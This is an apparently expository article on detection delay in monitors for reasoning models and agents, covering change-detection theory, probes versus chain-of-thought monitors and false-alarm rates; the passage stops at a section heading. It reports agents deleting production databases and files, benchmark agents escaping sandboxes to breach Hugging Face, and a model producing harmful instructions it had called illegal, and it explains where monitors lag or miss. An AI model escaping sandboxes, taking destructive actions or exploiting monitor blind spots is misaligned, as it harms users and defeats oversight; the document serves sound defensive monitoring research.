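# Detection Delay as a Design Criterion for Monitoring Reasoning Models

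## What detection delay is and why it matters for monitoring reasoning models

Detection delay is the time between a change in a process and the alarm that follows it. For an AI system, the relevant change is when the system settles on a harmful course, such as deleting a database it should have left alone. If a monitor raises the alarm within a few seconds, someone may be able to stop the deletion, but if it takes a minute, the monitor may only produce a record of what happened.

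Statisticians study this problem under the name quickest change detection. Observations arrive one after another and follow one distribution until an unknown moment, then a different one. A rule has to declare the change as fast as possible while raising few false alarms (*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, 2026). These goals conflict because waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms but lengthens the delay. The best-known rule, CUSUM, adds up evidence of a change and declares one when the total passes a threshold.

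Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues for putting such alarms on deployed language models. These alarms would monitor a long series of completed interactions, in which error rates or refusals might shift after a model update. The same idea applies within a single run, where an alarm would monitor what the model computes and writes while it works on one task.

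### Reasoning models and agents

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. A reasoning model is a language model that writes a chain of thought before it answers. This chain of thought consists of working notes, usually in ordinary language, in which the model restates the problem, tries an approach, and sometimes changes course. The notes can run to thousands of tokens. Safety researchers are interested in them because they may show how the model reached a decision. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) presents them as something to monitor when actions and final outputs alone reveal too little.

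However, a model's chain of thought is an imperfect record of its reasoning. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) gives the example of a model that called a request illegal in its chain of thought and concluded that it should not respond, but then wrote out the harmful instructions anyway.

An agent is a language model that acts through tools over many steps. At each step, the model writes some reasoning and then a tool call, which is structured text that names a program and its inputs, for example to run a command, send a message or delete a file. Ordinary software around the model executes the call and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes the next step. A run, or episode, is the whole sequence from the task to the finish. A tool call does nothing until the software executes it, so the software can also hold a call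 back or halt the agent.

### What monitors read

A text monitor reads only the text that the monitored model has received and written. In the simplest kind, called zero-shot, an operator gives a second language model a description of the bad behaviour and asks whether the transcript contains it. Others learn from labelled examples. Chan and colleagues prompted GPT-4.1 as a zero-shot monitor and fine-tuned ModernBERT, a much smaller text classifier, on labelled examples.

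A reasoning model's final answer may omit things that its chain of thought discusses openly. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) therefore recommends screening the answer and the reasoning separately, with a third tier for what appears in neither. The distinction matters for timing because a monitor that reads only the final answer cannot start until the reasoning is over.

That third tier is the activation monitor, or probe. As a model produces each token, every layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, which carry the model's intermediate results forward. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. Chan and colleagues' probe takes the last layer's activations at the final token of each sentence in the chain of thought, compresses them to 50 numbers, and combines those in a weighted sum that yields a probability. Training sets the weights using labelled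 examples. Running the probe takes far less computation than running the model, but it requires access to the model's internals, which an outside customer of an AI company normally lacks.

Operators can combine activation probes with a model-based reviewer. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring and the reviewer as the second, followed by an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response.

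### The timeline of a harmful run

Four moments matter in a run that goes wrong.

| Moment | Symbol | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | ν | The model settles on the harmful action, and continuing rarely changes it |
| First evidence in the text | e | The chain of thought or a tool call first gives the plan away |
| Alarm | τ | The monitor's score crosses its threshold |
| Harmful action | h | The software executes the damaging tool call |

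Three intervals follow from them:

- Detection delay is τ − ν, from commitment to the alarm.
- Verbalization lag is e − ν, from commitment to the first evidence in the text.
- Lead time is h − τ, from the alarm to the harmful action.

Delay and lead time add up to h − ν, the window between decision and damage. The monitor cannot change the length of that window, so a longer delay means a shorter lead time. If the alarm comes after the action, the lead time is negative. Even a positive lead time can be too short, because halting an agent takes time. If the response takes r seconds, the alarm is soon enough only when the delay plus r is shorter than the window.

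The events can occur in a different order from the one in the table. The first evidence in the text may come after the alarm, if the monitor reads activations, or after the damage, or never. A text monitor that reacts to evidence of the decision cannot have a delay shorter than the verbalization lag, because the text contains no such evidence before e. A probe reads activations, so this limit does not apply to it, but whether it does better in practice depends on whether a small classifier can detect the decision in the activations and on how many false alarms it raises.

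Commitment is the awkward moment to locate, since no token announces it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, work with questions that have two possible answers. At every token they compute how probable the model makes each answer as a continuation. Commitment is then the first position, before the answer is readable in the text, at which the eventual answer leads by a set margin and never loses the lead afterwards. "Never afterwards" means that the researcher needs the rest of the response to apply the definition. Commitment in this sense exists only in hindsight, and a live monitor has to guess at it. (Zhang and colleagues use "lead" for the distance from commitment to the readable answer. On the timeline above that distance is the verbalization lag.)

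An agent rarely chooses between two answers that a researcher can write down beforehand. Studies of agents often take the start of the bad behaviour as the change point instead. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026), for example, counts from an agent's first rogue step. The choice of change point affects the measured delay. If a model decides to misbehave at step 4 and first does so at step 7, an alarm at step 8 has a delay of four steps counted from the decision, but only one counted from the misbehaviour.

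If delay were simply τ − ν, the alarm time minus the change point, a monitor could get the best possible score by raising the alarm at the first token of every run. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses the standard remedy. It defines delay as (τ − ν)⁺, meaning τ − ν or zero, whichever is larger, so a premature alarm scores no better than one raised exactly at the change point. A separate condition sets a minimum for the average run length, the mean number of observations before a false alarm when no change occurs. The paper uses this definition to save computation by ending the reasoning once the answer has settled, but it suits a monitor for harm equally well. An alarm before the agent commits to a harmful action counts as a false alarm even if the run later turns bad, because the monitor must have responded to something other than the decision. Perhaps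 it responded to a suspicious email in the agent's inbox, and the same email would set it off in runs where the agent behaves well.

Delay can be measured in tokens for a single response or in steps for an agent, but it also needs to be measured in seconds because damage unfolds in real time. According to *Bistable by Construction* (2026), the time between an agent's actions is seconds in a fast loop of tool calls, tens of seconds when the agent runs heavy test suites, and minutes when a human has to approve each action. Two steps of lead time could therefore mean five seconds or ten minutes.

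### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

Most monitors produce a score at each reading, and the operator picks a threshold. Xie writes the alarm time as τ = inf{t ≥ 1 : Wₜ > b}, the first time t at which the detection statistic W exceeds the threshold b. The simplest W is the latest score. A rule that waits for more evidence might use a running total of the scores.

At a given threshold, recall is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both and never lowers either. To compare monitors without choosing a threshold, researchers usually report the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold varies. The AUROC equals the probability that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one, with ties counting as half. A value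 of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

An invented example shows what the AUROC leaves out. An engineer tests two monitors, A and B, on nine recorded runs of a maintenance agent, each ten steps long. In four of the runs the agent deletes a live database. The other five are harmless. Each monitor scores every step between 0 and 1, and the engineer takes the highest score in a run as the score of that run. As it happens, A and B give the same nine run scores:

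- harmful runs: 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4
- harmless runs: 0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1

The four harmful runs and five harmless runs form 20 pairs of one harmful and one harmless run. The harmful run scores higher in every pair except one, where it scores 0.4 and the harmless run scores 0.6, so both monitors have an AUROC of 0.95. With the threshold at 0.5, both flag three of the harmful runs and one of the harmless ones. On these figures, the engineer has no reason to prefer either monitor.

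The step-by-step scores distinguish them in the first harmful run, where the agent commits to the deletion at step 4, first mentions it in its reasoning at step 6, and carries it out at step 7.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Monitor B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

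Monitor A crosses the threshold at step 5, with a delay of one step and a lead time of two. Monitor B crosses it at step 8, when the tool output already shows that the database is gone, with a delay of four steps and a lead time of minus one. The AUROC doesn't reflect this difference because the engineer kept only the peak scores and discarded the steps at which they occurred.

Scoring single steps instead of whole runs only partly solves the problem. The engineer could label steps 4 to 10 as harmful and compute the AUROC over steps, which would penalize B for its low scores at steps 4 to 7. But shuffling the scores among those seven steps doesn't change the AUROC. A monitor that scores high at steps 4 to 6 and low afterward would get the same AUROC as one that scores low through step 7 and high at steps 8 to 10, although only the first could save the database.

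The false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per read or per episode. In the example, suppose that the one flagged harmless run exceeded the threshold at a single step. The monitor then flagged one of 50 harmless steps, a per-read rate of 2%, and one of five harmless runs, a per-episode rate of 20%. The gap grows with longer runs. If each read has an independent chance p of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a run of n reads is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 50, that is 39%. The chance is lower if false alarms cluster in a few runs.

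Which rate the operator should fix depends on what an alarm triggers. If each flag sends one tool call to a reviewer, the rate per call gives the review workload, as *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) points out. If a flag stops the whole agent, the relevant rate is the share of episodes with at least one flag. A good score on recorded data is therefore not enough for a working alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) treats the step from score to alarm as something to audit separately, including the unit in which alarms are counted, the data used to set the threshold, and whether the threshold carries over to new conditions.

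### Reviewing a run and stopping one

Much monitoring is done on runs that have already finished, as when a company searches last week's transcripts for misconduct or investigators reconstruct an incident. Delay matters little here because the monitor can read the whole transcript, including the outcome, and a flag is about as useful if it comes a few hours later. Recall and the reviewers' workload matter more, and the AUROC is a reasonable summary of how well a monitor ranks the cases. Monitors A and B are equally good for this purpose.

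Monitoring meant to stop an action can take two forms. One is a gate, which holds a tool call until a verdict arrives. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes one for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Most actions run freely inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and a separate agent approves or denies those that would cross its boundary. A gate creates lead time only for the calls it covers, and it slows the agent by pausing it at each one. The other form is a monitor that reads along while the agent keeps working. The agent doesn't wait for this monitor, so an alarm is useful only if the detection delay is short enough to stop the action.

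The tolerable delay varies widely. In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of the company PocketOS in nine seconds, according to Baba Aissa (2026), in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*. The founder, Jer Crane, lost three months of customer data. In September, another coding agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*. These figures show how long the deletions took, but not how much earlier a monitor could have noticed a problem. Still, a person alerted at the first deleted file is unlikely to save the rest within nine seconds, so only an automatic stop would be quick enough.

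An incident at OpenAI is at the other extreme. In July 2026, agents running a cybersecurity benchmark there escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have "paged our security team more than a day before" the breach. The monitor was not running at the time, so this lead time is the company's untested estimate. If the estimate is right, an alert could have come an hour late and still left the security team most of a day to respond, whereas a ten-second delay would have been too long in the PocketOS case.

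An operator who wants to prevent harm of this kind can tolerate only a limited number of false alarms, depending on how much time reviewers have or how many honest runs the operator is willing to interrupt. The operator needs to know which monitor raises the alarm soonest at a false-alarm rate within that limit, and whether that is soon enough to prevent the harm.

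## The theory of raising an alarm quickly with few false alarms

To judge whether a monitor is fast, an operator needs to know how fast the best possible monitor would be at the same rate of false alarms. Statisticians have worked on this question since factory inspectors began charting measurements to catch faulty machines. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) opens with a stream of random numbers with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. From the 500th number on, the average is 0.1. The change is too small to see on a plot, but a good detection rule finds it after about 500 more numbers.

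### Stopping times and false alarms

The basic model has one observation per time step (X₁, X₂, X₃, ...). Observations have distribution f₀ before the change point ν and f₁ from ν onward. Each observation could be the monitor's score for one token or one agent step. The textbook version assumes the observations are independent and the operator knows both distributions.

An alarm rule is a stopping time τ, meaning the decision to raise the alarm at observation n may depend only on X₁ to Xₙ. This rules out the hindsight that Zhang and colleagues' definition of commitment depends on.

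In this notation, the average run length (ARL) is E∞[τ], where the ∞ means the change never happens. Its reciprocal is the false-alarm rate per observation. An ARL of 100 tokens would mean about 50 false alarms in a harmless chain of thought of 5,000 tokens. For most good rules, the wait for a false alarm is roughly memoryless, so the probability of at least one in a harmless run of n tokens is about 1 − e^(−n/ARL). With an ARL of 10,000 tokens, that probability is about 39% for a 5,000-token run. An operator who wants false alarms in only 1% of such runs needs an ARL of about 500,000 tokens.

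The average run length (ARL) is a slightly awkward measure for runs of limited length, because it averages over a stream that could go on forever. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) instead limits the probability of any false alarm by the end of the horizon. It measures delay by the probability that the alarm comes at least ℓ observations after the change. The false alarm probability is closer to how an operator would count interrupted runs, but most classical results use the ARL.

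### Three measures of delay

The delay in a single run is τ − ν. To compare rules, statisticians average the delay over many possible streams, and the average depends on what they assume about ν.

Albert Shiryaev treated ν as random, with known probabilities. In his standard model, if the change has not yet happened, each new observation has the same small chance ρ of being the first after it. The aim is to minimize the average of (τ − ν)⁺ while keeping the probability of a premature alarm, P(τ < ν), below a limit α. The best rule updates the probability that the change has already happened and raises the alarm when this probability reaches a threshold. The prior is difficult to set for agents because operators rarely know how often an agent turns harmful. Shiryaev's model also assumes that every stream changes eventually, whereas most agent runs never turn harmful.

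Moshe Pollak treated ν as a fixed but unknown number and prepared for the worst one:

sup over ν of E_ν[τ − ν | τ ≥ ν]

One way to measure detection delay is to average it separately for each possible change point, counting only the streams with no false alarm before the change, and then take the largest of those averages.

Gary Lorden's criterion also takes the worst case over the data before the change:

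sup over ν of ess sup E_ν[(τ − ν)⁺ | X₁, …, X_(ν−1)]

The "ess sup" is the largest value over all past data, ignoring histories that have probability zero. It matters for rules that some histories can leave slow to detect a change. Suppose a monitor adds up evidence without ever resetting, and each harmless token lowers its total by half a unit. After 1,000 harmless tokens the total is near −500, and a change at that point could go unnoticed for another 1,000 tokens. Lorden's criterion measures a rule's delay under the least favorable history. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* uses this criterion to decide when a model can stop reasoning. In that paper, the change is the move from a region where the model's answers are right less than 20% of the time to one where they are right more than 60% of the time.

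Lorden's criterion looks like the most pessimistic of the three, and for any given rule its value is at least as large as Pollak's. *Sequential change detection revisited* (Moustakides, 2008) shows that the criteria also differ in what they assume about the cause of the change. Shiryaev's and Pollak's fit a change that occurs independently of the observations, while Lorden's fits one that the observed history may trigger. Lorden's therefore fits an agent that reads an email and then decides to misuse what it found there, since the monitor has seen the email too.

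Moustakides therefore warns that simulations favor rules that rely on the change time being independent of the observations when researchers pick that time arbitrarily. By the same argument, a test that splices harmful behavior into transcripts at random positions could overstate how well a monitor would do on agents that respond to what they read.

### CUSUM step by step

E. S. Page proposed CUSUM in 1954, and it rests on one quantity, the log-likelihood ratio of an observation:

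ln L(x) = ln( f₁(x) / f₀(x) )

The log-likelihood ratio of an observation x is positive if x is more probable after the change than before it, and negative if x is less probable. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. One nat of evidence multiplies the odds of a change by e, or about 2.7.

Suppose that a monitor's scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 on harmless tokens and mean 1 after the change, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The constants in the two densities cancel, which leaves

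ln L(x) = [x² − (x − 1)²] / 2 = x − ½

On harmless tokens the average of x − ½ is −½, so a running total of the evidence drifts down. After the change the average is +½, and the total climbs. The natural signal of a change is therefore a rise of the total above its lowest point so far. Page's rule raises the alarm when this rise reaches a threshold b. There is no need to store the past, because the rise W obeys a simple recursion:

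Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ln L(Xₙ)), starting from W₀ = 0

Here is the rule on eight invented scores. The change comes at observation 5 and the threshold is 3.

| Observation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score x | 0.3 | −0.8 | 1.1 | −0.4 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| Evidence x − ½ | −0.2 | −1.3 | 0.6 | −0.9 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Total without reset | −0.2 | −1.5 | −0.9 | −1.8 | −1.4 | −0.3 | −0.1 | 1.5 |
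| CUSUM W | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 3.3 |

The third score is high by chance and lifts W to 0.6. The fourth would take W to −0.3, so it resets to zero. From observation 5 on, W rises to 3.3 and triggers the alarm at observation 8, a delay of three observations. Without resets, the total at that point is only 1.5, because the harmless scores at the start lowered it. The first score after the change, 0.9, is lower than the harmless 1.1 at observation 3, so a threshold on single scores low enough to catch it would also have flagged the harmless score.

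Because of the reset, the worst state CUSUM can be in when the change arrives is W = 0, which is also its starting state. Veeravalli and Banerjee show that its worst-case delay is therefore the same under Lorden's and Pollak's criteria, and equals the average delay when the change comes at the first observation. Researchers can measure this delay in a simulation without searching over change points or histories.

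CUSUM can detect a change faster than the moving average many engineers would use to smooth the scores. *A Numerical Approach to Performance Analysis of Quickest Change-Point Detection Procedures* (Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, 2009) reports earlier results on a moving average that gives recent observations exponentially more weight. Even with its best settings, this average took 23% longer than CUSUM to detect a shift in the mean of a Gaussian process.

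### The lower bound on delay

The average of ln L(X) after the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from f₀ to f₁, written D(f₁‖f₀) or just D. It measures how much evidence each observation supplies once the change has happened. In the example with two bell curves, D is 0.5 nats. In 1971 Lorden proved that every rule with an ARL of at least γ has a worst-case delay of at least about

ln γ / D

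and that CUSUM achieves this as γ grows. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal under Lorden's criterion at every ARL, as *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of Lorden's work, recounts.

The delay grows with the logarithm of γ because the chance of harmless data reaching the alarm threshold falls exponentially as the threshold rises. On a harmless stream, the product of the likelihood ratios from any fixed starting point has an average of 1 at every step, and the chance that it ever reaches e^b is at most e^(−b). Each new observation is another possible starting point, so it takes on the order of e^b observations before one of these products reaches e^b. A threshold of b = ln γ therefore guarantees an ARL of at least γ. After the change, the total climbs by D per observation and reaches ln γ in about ln γ / D observations.

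No other rule can do much better. Suppose a rule usually stops within L observations of the change, with less than V nats of evidence. On harmless data, it would then stop within the same stretch of L observations with probability at least roughly e^(−V). But if the rule has an ARL of γ, there must be a stretch in which this probability is at most L/γ. So V has to be close to ln γ, and collecting that much evidence takes about ln γ / D observations.

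Under this formula, detection delay is more sensitive to weak evidence than to strict false-alarm limits. An operator who raises the ARL from 100 to 10,000 only doubles the delay, which is the same increase caused by halving the evidence per observation.

### The exact optimum under Pollak's criterion

CUSUM was proved optimal under Lorden's criterion, but the question of which rule is optimal under Pollak's stayed open much longer. The main candidates are variants of the Shiryaev–Roberts rule, which uses the statistic Rₙ = (1 + Rₙ₋₁) · L(Xₙ). This statistic sums the likelihood ratios for all possible starting points of the change, whereas CUSUM uses only the most likely one. According to *Beyond boundaries*, CUSUM is faster when the change comes early and Shiryaev–Roberts is faster when it comes late.

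Pollak showed in 1985 that if the statistic starts from a suitably random value, the gap between its delay and the optimum shrinks to zero as the ARL grows. In 2009, Moustakides and colleagues described the exact optimum as still an open problem, and found numerically that a well-chosen fixed starting value did at least as well as Pollak's random one.

*Pollak's Minimax Quickest Change Detection* (Tajer, 2026) solves the problem for every finite ARL above 1, for independent observations with known distributions. The method fixes a delay r and finds the largest ARL that any rule can have if its average delay is at most r for every change point. The unknowns are the probabilities, for each history of observations, that the rule has not yet raised the alarm. With r fixed, all the constraints are linear in these probabilities. The optimal delay is the smallest r at which the largest ARL reaches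 the required level.

The rules that come close to the optimum have the form Mₙ = ωₙ + L(Xₙ) · Mₙ₋₁, where the added terms ωₙ and the alarm thresholds may change over time. Holding both constant gives the Shiryaev–Roberts rule. In one example with yes-or-no observations, Tajer proves that the optimum is strictly better than any rule of the Shiryaev–Roberts type with a constant threshold. For monitoring, the gain is probably small because the older rules are already close to optimal at a high ARL, so a better score would usually help more.

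### Imperfect scores

Real monitors output a trained or prompted score s rather than a log-likelihood ratio. To run CUSUM on this score, an operator has to subtract an offset k so that the increments Y = s(X) − k are negative on average before the change and positive on average after it. Igor Itkin works out the delay of such a rule in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*.

The first step is to find the positive number ω for which the average of e^(ωY) on harmless data is exactly 1. A likelihood ratio has this property, so multiplying by ω converts the score into something that behaves like nats as far as false alarms are concerned. A threshold of h on the score then gives an ARL of about e^(ωh). After the change, the total climbs by E₁[Y] per observation, where E₁ is the average after the change, so the delay is about h / E₁[Y]. Eliminating h gives

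delay ≈ ln(ARL) / I, where I = ω · E₁[Y]

Here, I denotes the information rate of the score. If the score is the true log-likelihood ratio, then ω = 1 and I = D, which recovers Lorden's formula.

The proof that no score can beat D takes two lines. The Donsker–Varadhan formula from probability theory holds for any function f with a finite average of e^f on harmless data:

E₁[f] − ln E₀[e^f] ≤ D

With f = ωY, the second term is ln 1 = 0 by the choice of ω, so I ≤ D. Equality holds only when ωY is the log-likelihood ratio.

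Rescaling the increments leaves the rate I unchanged. If the operator doubles every increment, ω halves and E₁[Y] doubles. The threshold must also double to keep the same ARL, so the alarms come at the same tokens. Temperature scaling, a common way to make a classifier's confidence more accurate, divides the log-odds by a constant, so it cannot shorten the delay. Itkin found that a more flexible recalibration, which could change the shape of the score, helped only a little on hallucination data.

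The offset, however, does affect the delay. In the example with two bell curves, an increment of x − k has an information rate of 2k(1 − k). Lowering k from ½ to ¼ reduces this rate from 0.5 to 0.375 nats and makes the delay a third longer. Discarding detail also lengthens the delay. If the monitor reports only whether x exceeds ½, the rate falls from 0.5 to 0.31 nats and the delay grows by about 60%. A text monitor that answers yes or no at each step could lose information in this way if the model behind it can distinguish finer degrees of suspicion.

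### Early weak evidence against late strong evidence

The formula makes it possible to compare the two kinds of monitor. The following numbers are invented, and the results are plain arithmetic on them, not measurements. A text monitor gains 0.5 nats per token but has nothing to go on for the first 40 tokens after commitment, because the model has not yet written anything revealing. A probe gains only 0.1 nats per token, but it starts at once. Their delays are

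text: 40 + ln(ARL) / 0.5  probe: ln(ARL) / 0.1

At an ARL of 100, the text monitor takes about 49 tokens to raise an alarm and the probe takes about 46. At an ARL of 10,000, the text monitor takes about 58 and the probe about 92. The two delays are equal at ln(ARL) = 5, or an ARL of about 148, and above that the text monitor is faster. The probe's earlier start saves a fixed number of tokens, but the delay caused by its weaker evidence grows as the false-alarm limit gets stricter.

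Unfortunately, the formula is asymptotic. It gives the leading term for a very large ARL and drops a constant, and for a weak monitor this constant is large. A standard refinement for bell-shaped scores uses an effective threshold u, slightly above b:

ARL ≈ (e^u − u − 1) / D  delay ≈ (e^(−u) + u − 1) / D

For a large ARL, this amounts to adding (ln D − 1)/D to the simple formula. The correction is about −3 tokens for the text monitor and −33 for the probe.

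| ARL | Text, simple formula | Probe, simple formula | Text, refined | Probe, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49 | 46 | 46 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 54 | 69 | 50 | 37 |
| 10,000 | 58 | 92 | 55 | 59 |
| 500,000 | 66 | 131 | 63 | 98 |

With the refinement, the order reverses near an ARL of 6,000 instead of 148. The qualitative conclusion still holds, but ln(ARL)/I with estimated information rates is too inaccurate for choosing between two real monitors. Even refined formulas can be inaccurate when the limit on false alarms is loose. Veeravalli and Banerjee compare one such formula with simulations of Shiryaev's rule for a shift in the mean from 0 to 1. When 12% of alarms were premature, the formula gave a delay of 10.3 observations and the simulation gave 6.9. When about six in a million were premature, the delays were 30.2 and 27.6.

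The top row of the table also matters little in practice. At an ARL of 100, the text monitor has about a one-in-three chance of raising an alarm by accident during the 40 tokens in which it has no evidence. The limit of false alarms in 1% of harmless 5,000-token runs corresponds to the bottom row, where the text monitor is faster by either formula.

An operator can combine the probe and the text monitor. If their evidence were independent, the combined monitor would have 4 nats from the probe by token 40 and gain 0.6 nats per token after that. By the simple formula, it would reach the 9.2 nats needed for an ARL of 10,000 at about token 49, sooner than either would alone. Real probes and text monitors probably pick up some of the same evidence, so the gain would be smaller.

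### What a probe can and cannot add

The example assumes that the probe has evidence while the text monitor has none. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Xueping Gao proves a proposition that limits how to interpret such a gap. Let O be everything the observer can see at the moment of monitoring, including all the text the model has processed. For a fixed model, the activations A are then a deterministic function of O, so any rule that uses A can be applied to O by first computing the activations from the text. Once O is known, A carries no further information about the outcome Y (I(Y; A | O) = 0), so an ideal reader of the full context can do at least as well as any probe.

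A probe's advantage can then have only two sources. The first is computation. The ideal reader may have to run a copy of the monitored model, which a small text classifier or a prompted language model cannot do. The 40-token lag in the example comes from this kind of limit. If the probe detects the decision at the first token, the text up to that token already determines what the probe found, although no practical reader could work it out. The verbalization lag delays readers that rely on explicit statements in the text.

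The other source is text withheld from the monitor. A company may hide the chain of thought from its customers, or an operator may pass on only the tool calls to save money. If a probe beats a monitor that reads only tool calls, its advantage may come from the chain of thought, which a text monitor with access could also have read. Gao therefore asks that comparisons disclose any withheld text, and adds that a probe's better score on held-out data is not evidence of privileged information or hidden intent.

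Probes can still be useful. Reading a decision from activations that the model has already computed may take far less computation than reconstructing it from text, and a monitor that has seconds to act cannot wait for an ideal reader. But the proposition fits Xie's advice to build monitoring on the observable history first and treat internal representations as an optional refinement. Xie gives the practical reasons that internal representations tend to be specific to one model and that the people doing the monitoring may not have access to them.

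### Where the assumptions fail

Independence is the least realistic assumption for language models, because every token depends on the ones before it. If a monitor smooths its score over ten tokens, one odd token affects ten readings and CUSUM counts it ten times, so the guarantee that a threshold of b gives an ARL of at least e^b no longer holds. The theory can handle dependence in principle. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe a result by Tze Leung Lai in which the log-likelihood ratio of each observation is conditional on all earlier ones. If the running average of this ratio after the change settles at a value I, the bound becomes ln γ / I, and a generalized CUSUM achieves it for large γ. However, the conditional distributions are hard to know. Itkin found that neither the formula for independent data nor the asymptotic correction for dependence predicted the measured delay well on hallucination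 scores.

Xie's case for sequential monitoring of language models also begins with dependence. In deployment, a prompt may depend on everything that came before it, including the model's earlier answers and the user's reactions to them. Xie therefore treats each interaction as a prompt, a response and feedback, and the whole series as one dependent process. A change is then a shift in how the monitored score behaves given the past. Xie notes that after an alarm, the operator may have to suspend guarantees based on the old behavior and establish them again.

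An operator can estimate f₀ from harmless runs, which are plentiful, but the assumption that f₁ is also known is harder to meet because harmful runs are rare and varied, and the next one may look like none of the recorded ones. One solution is the generalized likelihood ratio, which searches at every step over all possible starting points and a family of candidates for f₁, and uses the combination that fits the data best. Lorden showed that for a standard family of distributions this achieves the same leading term, ln γ / D, as when f₁ is known. It takes more computation because it loses the simple recursion and has to revisit past observations, although some versions use only a recent window. Another solution is to design the rule for the least favorable pair of distributions within some range of uncertainty. This keeps the recursion, and Veeravalli and Banerjee report that it can do much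 better than the generalized likelihood ratio at moderate false-alarm rates.

The model also assumes that the monitor reads every observation, which is expensive if each reading is a call to a large language model. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe a variant of Shiryaev's rule that skips observations while the probability of a change is low. In their Gaussian example, the variant used less than half as many observations before the change as the original rule, and its delay stayed within 10% of the original's.

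Finally, the textbook theory assumes that the change is permanent, but a reasoning model may consider a harmful plan, drop it and come back to it later. A harmful run also ends. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) points out that the usual delay criteria may be inappropriate when a late detection is as bad as a missed one.

### Alarms with a deadline

An agent about to delete a database creates such a deadline. In the notation of the timeline, the alarm has to come within h − ν − r of the commitment. The average delay can be misleading here. Suppose this window is ten tokens. A monitor that always takes nine tokens stops every deletion. One that takes one token half the time and 15 tokens the other half has a lower average, eight tokens, but stops only half of the deletions.

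*Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* (Tajer and Heydari, 2026) judges a detection rule by its probability of success instead of its average delay. An alarm succeeds if ν ≤ τ < ν + ξ, where ξ is the length of the window in observations. All alarms inside the window count equally, and a later alarm counts as a miss. The limit on false alarms is still a minimum ARL. The paper also allows several temporary changes in one stream, so a rule that misses the first change can still catch a later one.

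When the window is a single observation, there is no time to collect evidence, and the optimal rule looks only at the latest likelihood ratio. This is Walter Shewhart's control chart, which is older than CUSUM. For longer windows, the best statistic is a Shiryaev–Roberts sum that covers only starting points within the last ξ observations:

L(Xₙ) + L(Xₙ)L(Xₙ₋₁) + … + L(Xₙ)L(Xₙ₋₁)⋯L(Xₙ₋ξ₊₁)

Change points further back don't matter, since the deadline for detecting them has passed. The exactly optimal rule compares this sum with a threshold that depends on the recent observations, because waiting is sometimes better when the evidence so far would still be useful at the next step. For windows of two or more observations, Tajer and Heydari prove exact optimality for an average over possible change points, but not for the worst case.

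A constant threshold is close to optimal in the worst case too, when the ARL and the window are both large and the window is longer than about ln(ARL)/D. If the window is clearly shorter than that, the argument behind the lower bound implies that for some change points the chance of an alarm in time goes to zero as the ARL grows. With an ARL of 10,000, a monitor needs a window of about 18 tokens if D is 0.5 nats per token, and about 92 tokens if D is 0.1.

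Tajer and Heydari's model still fits agents imperfectly. They assume that the operator fixes ξ beforehand and that every observation in the window follows f₁. The number of tokens between an agent's commitment and its tool call varies from run to run, so an operator would have to design for the shortest window worth covering. A text monitor with a verbalization lag also violates the second assumption, because the first part of its window looks like harmless text. If the lag is 40 tokens and the tool call comes after 30, that monitor can raise an alarm in time only by accident, whatever threshold is set on its score.

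## Measuring when a model has settled on its answer

Change detection theory treats the change point ν as a fact about the stream, but nobody can directly observe when a reasoning model settles on its answer. Researchers have to estimate that moment by experiment before they can measure how late an alarm was. Most cut off a finished chain of thought partway through and test what the model would answer from there. Different tests can give very different estimates. On one arithmetic problem discussed below, one test places commitment in the first tenth of the reasoning and another in the last fifth.

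*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between whether a model can give the correct answer when asked at a certain point and whether that answer stays correct at every later point tested. Only the second counts as commitment, since a model may have the correct answer available early and later change to a wrong one.

### Forcing an early answer

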